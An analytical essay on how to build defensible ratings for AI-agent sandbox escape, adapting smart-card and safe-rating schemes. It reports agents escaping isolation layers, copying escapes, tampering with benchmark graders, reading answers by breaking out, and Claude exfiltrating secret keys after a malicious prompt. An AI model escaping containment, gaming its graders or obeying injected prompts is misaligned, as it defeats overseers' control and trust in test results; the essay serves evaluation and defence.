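The total is 26, which counts as "moderate" (25 to 30). This customer required the top rating, "high", for which a chip needs 31. The lower ratings are "enhanced-basic" (21 to 24) and "basic" (16 to 20). In the table, an "expert" can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones, a "proficient" attacker follows existing procedures, and "specialized" equipment costs between €10,000 and €200,000.

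Separate scores for finding and repeating an attack matter especially for software. *Cyber Underwriters Lab*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, argues against UL-style ratings for computer security, partly because a sophisticated attack takes almost no effort to copy once someone has found it. The smart card tables can record this difference. If the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, the repeat phase gets no points. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents copied what one had found. A single figure for the effort needed to escape an isolation layer would hide the difference between finding an escape and repeating it.

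The points also show how much of a rating depends on things outside the product. In Thiebeauld's example, six points come from design information that the attacker would have to get from the developer. If somebody leaked that information, the total would fall to 20, which is only "basic", even though the chip hadn't changed. Linux and gVisor can't get these points because their source code is public.

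Suppose an AI agent let a merely proficient attacker find the same attack in under a day. The points for finding it would fall from 3 to 1 for time and from 5 to 2 for expertise. The total would fall from 26 to 21. The calculation is hypothetical, but the people who maintain such tables have noticed the issue. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists agentic AI as a new topic for an industry group that is working out how to rate attacks on software.

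### Judgement and ageing

The arithmetic is simple, but experts have to choose the inputs. ENISA expects the developer, the laboratory and the certification body to discuss the result, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. Evaluators often estimate the effort of repeating an attack without carrying it out. They seldom spend more than three months attacking a product, so rating an attack that would take more than four months requires extrapolation. ENISA requires evaluators to justify the extrapolation with measurements or analysis, and rules out intuition and lucky successes.

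The tables go out of date as equipment becomes cheaper and more widely available, so ENISA expects to revise them. A rating can also fall as knowledge spreads. The work of inventing a new type of attack earns points only until a date that the certification bodies set, after which evaluators treat the attack as an existing technique. Thiebeauld says a certificate is valid only on the day of issue and that there is no obvious rule for managing the risk afterwards.

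ENISA's guide describes known types of attack but tells laboratories not to treat the list as complete. That is better than a fixed tool list, but a laboratory still can't give points to an attack that nobody has thought of.

Software makes this harder. O'Donoghue points out that the card method focuses on physical attacks and barely considers attacks with several parts. It also suits products that are hard to update, whereas connected devices are patched regularly. His group's draft levels for software rely more on description. A product resists a low-level attack if it withstands someone with little knowledge of the target, limited time and public tools. At the top level, attackers are assumed to have deep knowledge, plenty of time and tools they built themselves.

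*Cyber Underwriters Lab* objects more broadly that software changes too quickly for ratings to last, that testing a product of reasonable size would cost millions of dollars, and that a certified component may fail when it interacts with others. It also questions whether a rating can be anything but binary, since a vulnerability either exists or doesn't.

The last objection goes too far, because two vulnerable systems can differ greatly in how much an attacker must spend. The objection about cost is now weaker, at least for tests of known weaknesses, since many SandboxEscapeBench runs were cheap. But software still changes too quickly, and now attackers do too. OpenAI's rebuilt package service kept agents off the internet for less than two days.

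### What a rating for agent escape would have to state

A défensible measure would have to specify the **attacker**. For safes, UL specifies the tools and lets skilled testers prepare. For an AI agent, the measure would have to specify the exact model, its tools and its elicitation, meaning how testers prompt and equip it to get its best performance. Results varied greatly with the model in SandboxEscapeBench and with the instructions in Anthropic's Siren tests. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack is a reason to also state how many agents there are and whether they can communicate.

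A defensible measure would have to specify the **attempt budget**. Marchand and colleagues' results depend on both the number of tokens and how the agent can divide them among attempts. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating an environment as effectively secure if an agent has spent, say, $10,000 without compromising it. The paper calls this a coarse proxy and not a guarantee. The budget should also exclude time when no attack was possible. Under UL's rules, for example, the clock would have stopped when Mythos Preview's sandboxes crashed.

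A rating has to cover the whole boundary, so it must list the services an agent is permitted to use and what the agent can do with them. Anthropic reports that gVisor, the system call filter and the virtual machine software in its products were dependable, but a network proxy written by its own engineers failed. The company now thinks of each permitted web address as granting access to every function the agent can reach there. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) compared eight setups for testing coding agents, including their own, and found that none fully prevented the misuse of permitted services.

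People can be tempted to rate only the part of a system that is easiest to measure. *Afterword by Matt Blaze* describes this problem in cryptography, where people can estimate the work needed to break a cipher and then misuse that estimate as a measure of the whole system. Configuration also matters. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, in which 69% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

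A defensible measure would have to specify the patch level tested and an expiry date. Trail of Bits tested a virtual machine at three patch levels and reported a result for each. Without the patch level, an operator can't tell whether a result applies to the installed version. Thiebeauld's point about certificates is a reason to give the rating an expiry date, but a major update or a much stronger model could make the rating obsolete sooner.

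**A measure has to define escape.** UL specifies how large an opening counts as failure, and Google's kvmCTF separates a crash from a full escape. According to Rashidi, the 2026 Pwn2Own rules for coding agents required entrants to cross a security boundary through a common use of the agent, and excluded attacks that needed an unsafe or permission-free mode. Those rules are reasonable for a contest, but an operator who runs agents without permission checks would need a broader definition.

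A rating should count censored attempts separately from ordinary failures. A censored attempt ends before anyone can tell whether it would have succeeded, for example because the budget ran out, the sandbox crashed or the model refused to continue. Mythos Preview's crashed runs in SandboxEscapeBench were censored in this way. Abdelnabi and colleagues also want evaluators to repeat tests and report the spread and the worst case as well as the average. In an exercise at Anthropic, Claude followed a malicious prompt and sent out secret login keys in 24 of 25 tries. Someone who ran the prompt once would have had a small chance of seeing only the one failed attempt.

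A defensible measure would have to specify who tests the boundary and what access they have. An early proposal for a "Cyber UL" on the security site Packet Storm describes safecrackers who could earn money and a reputation by disproving a manufacturer's claims. Edera had the opposite incentive when it tested its own isolation product. Independent testers also need access. METR had to rely mostly on transcripts that OpenAI selected.

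**How later escapes will check the rating.** A rating is partly a prediction, so its publisher should say in advance what would count against it. Thiebeauld calls for more forensic work to monitor risk once products are in use, much as METR has called for incident logs. If agents escape from highly rated boundaries as often as from poorly rated ones under similar use, the rating doesn't work. Checking this requires counting the runs without an escape as well as the escapes.

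### Protecting the test from the agent

Even a complete description is of little use if the agent can interfere with the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the test environment must be more secure than its target. An agent asked to find a subtle flaw in a well-checked cryptographic library may find it easier to break out of its container on an ordinary Linux system and read the answer.

This requirement is manageable for a container, because testers can run the container inside a virtual machine, as in SandboxEscapeBench. It is harder to meet for an operator's strongest layer, because the operator has no stronger layer to put around it. Testers could use a separate physical machine with no network connection and nothing valuable on it, but the test would then leave out the permitted services that agents have used to get out.

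Houlamy and colleagues treat testing an agent as "adversarial measurement", in which the subject can tamper with the instrument. They cite an automated auditor that scored nearly perfectly on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. Their system, SplitBench, runs the agent's code in one environment, and stores the expected answers and makes the final grading decision in another. They converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to SplitBench and tried 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none.

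In a separate test, agents that could read the grading code attacked the converted tasks, and SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Most of the other attempts succeeded because the original tasks had weak tests. Separating the grader therefore prevents forged results, but it can't fix a task whose tests accept wrong answers. An escape test has a similar weakness if the agent can obtain the flag by an unintended route, as happened during the development of SandboxEscapeBench.

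Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend canaries, random values hidden in places that an honest participant has no reason to visit. An agent that repeats one has left its permitted area, so evaluators shouldn't trust its score. If an agent repeats none, that is weaker evidence that it stayed inside, since it might have avoided the canaries or taken a route that has none.

A benchmark also becomes outdated as its solutions appear online and enter training data. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's purchases change. They suggest keeping some tasks fixed so that evaluators can compare results over time, and adding others based on recent vulnerabilities.

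### What developers do now

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its strongest models continually test its containment. This should help with ageing, because the attacker in the test improves along with the models. But it doesn't replace an outside tester, because another model might find a way out that OpenAI's models missed.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a score, a safety case can include details like the permitted services and the assumptions behind a test. But its conclusion is only as good as its evidence, and a weak step can be as hard to spot in a long document as in a number.

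METR's best guess, in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. The review covered much more than isolation, but the same distinction applies to a containment boundary. If a boundary has held because the agents were not capable enough to break it, its record is little evidence of how it will hold against the next model.

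### Objections to publishing ratings

A published rating could help attackers by showing them which boundary to attack, and a detailed patch state could reveal missing fixes. But Blaze notes that the safe trade's reticence makes it hard for customers to judge a safe for themselves. ENISA publishes the scoring rules and general descriptions of attacks, while the certification bodies hold the detailed examples. An AI company could similarly publish the conditions and result of an escape test without the method, and give customers the patch details privately, though attackers would still learn which products did badly.

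Ratings can also become targets that makers optimize for. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to the format of a benchmark. The maker of an isolation layer could similarly block the known tests and neglect everything else, much as a safe maker could put all its effort into the door. Keeping the tests secret and changing them makes this harder, but also makes the result harder for outsiders to check. *Cyber Underwriters Lab* also raises the concern that a rating body could end up charging companies for a seal they can't do without.

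The hardest problem is that a stronger model can make an accurate rating misleading, and an expiry date helps only if people respect it. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers used intrusion detection data from the 1990s for over a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years. Testing also takes time. ENISA suggests about three person-months for a new smart-card chip. If one person had started testing an isolation layer with Claude Opus 4.5 in early January 2026 and taken that long, the rating would have appeared in early April, just as Anthropic announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview.
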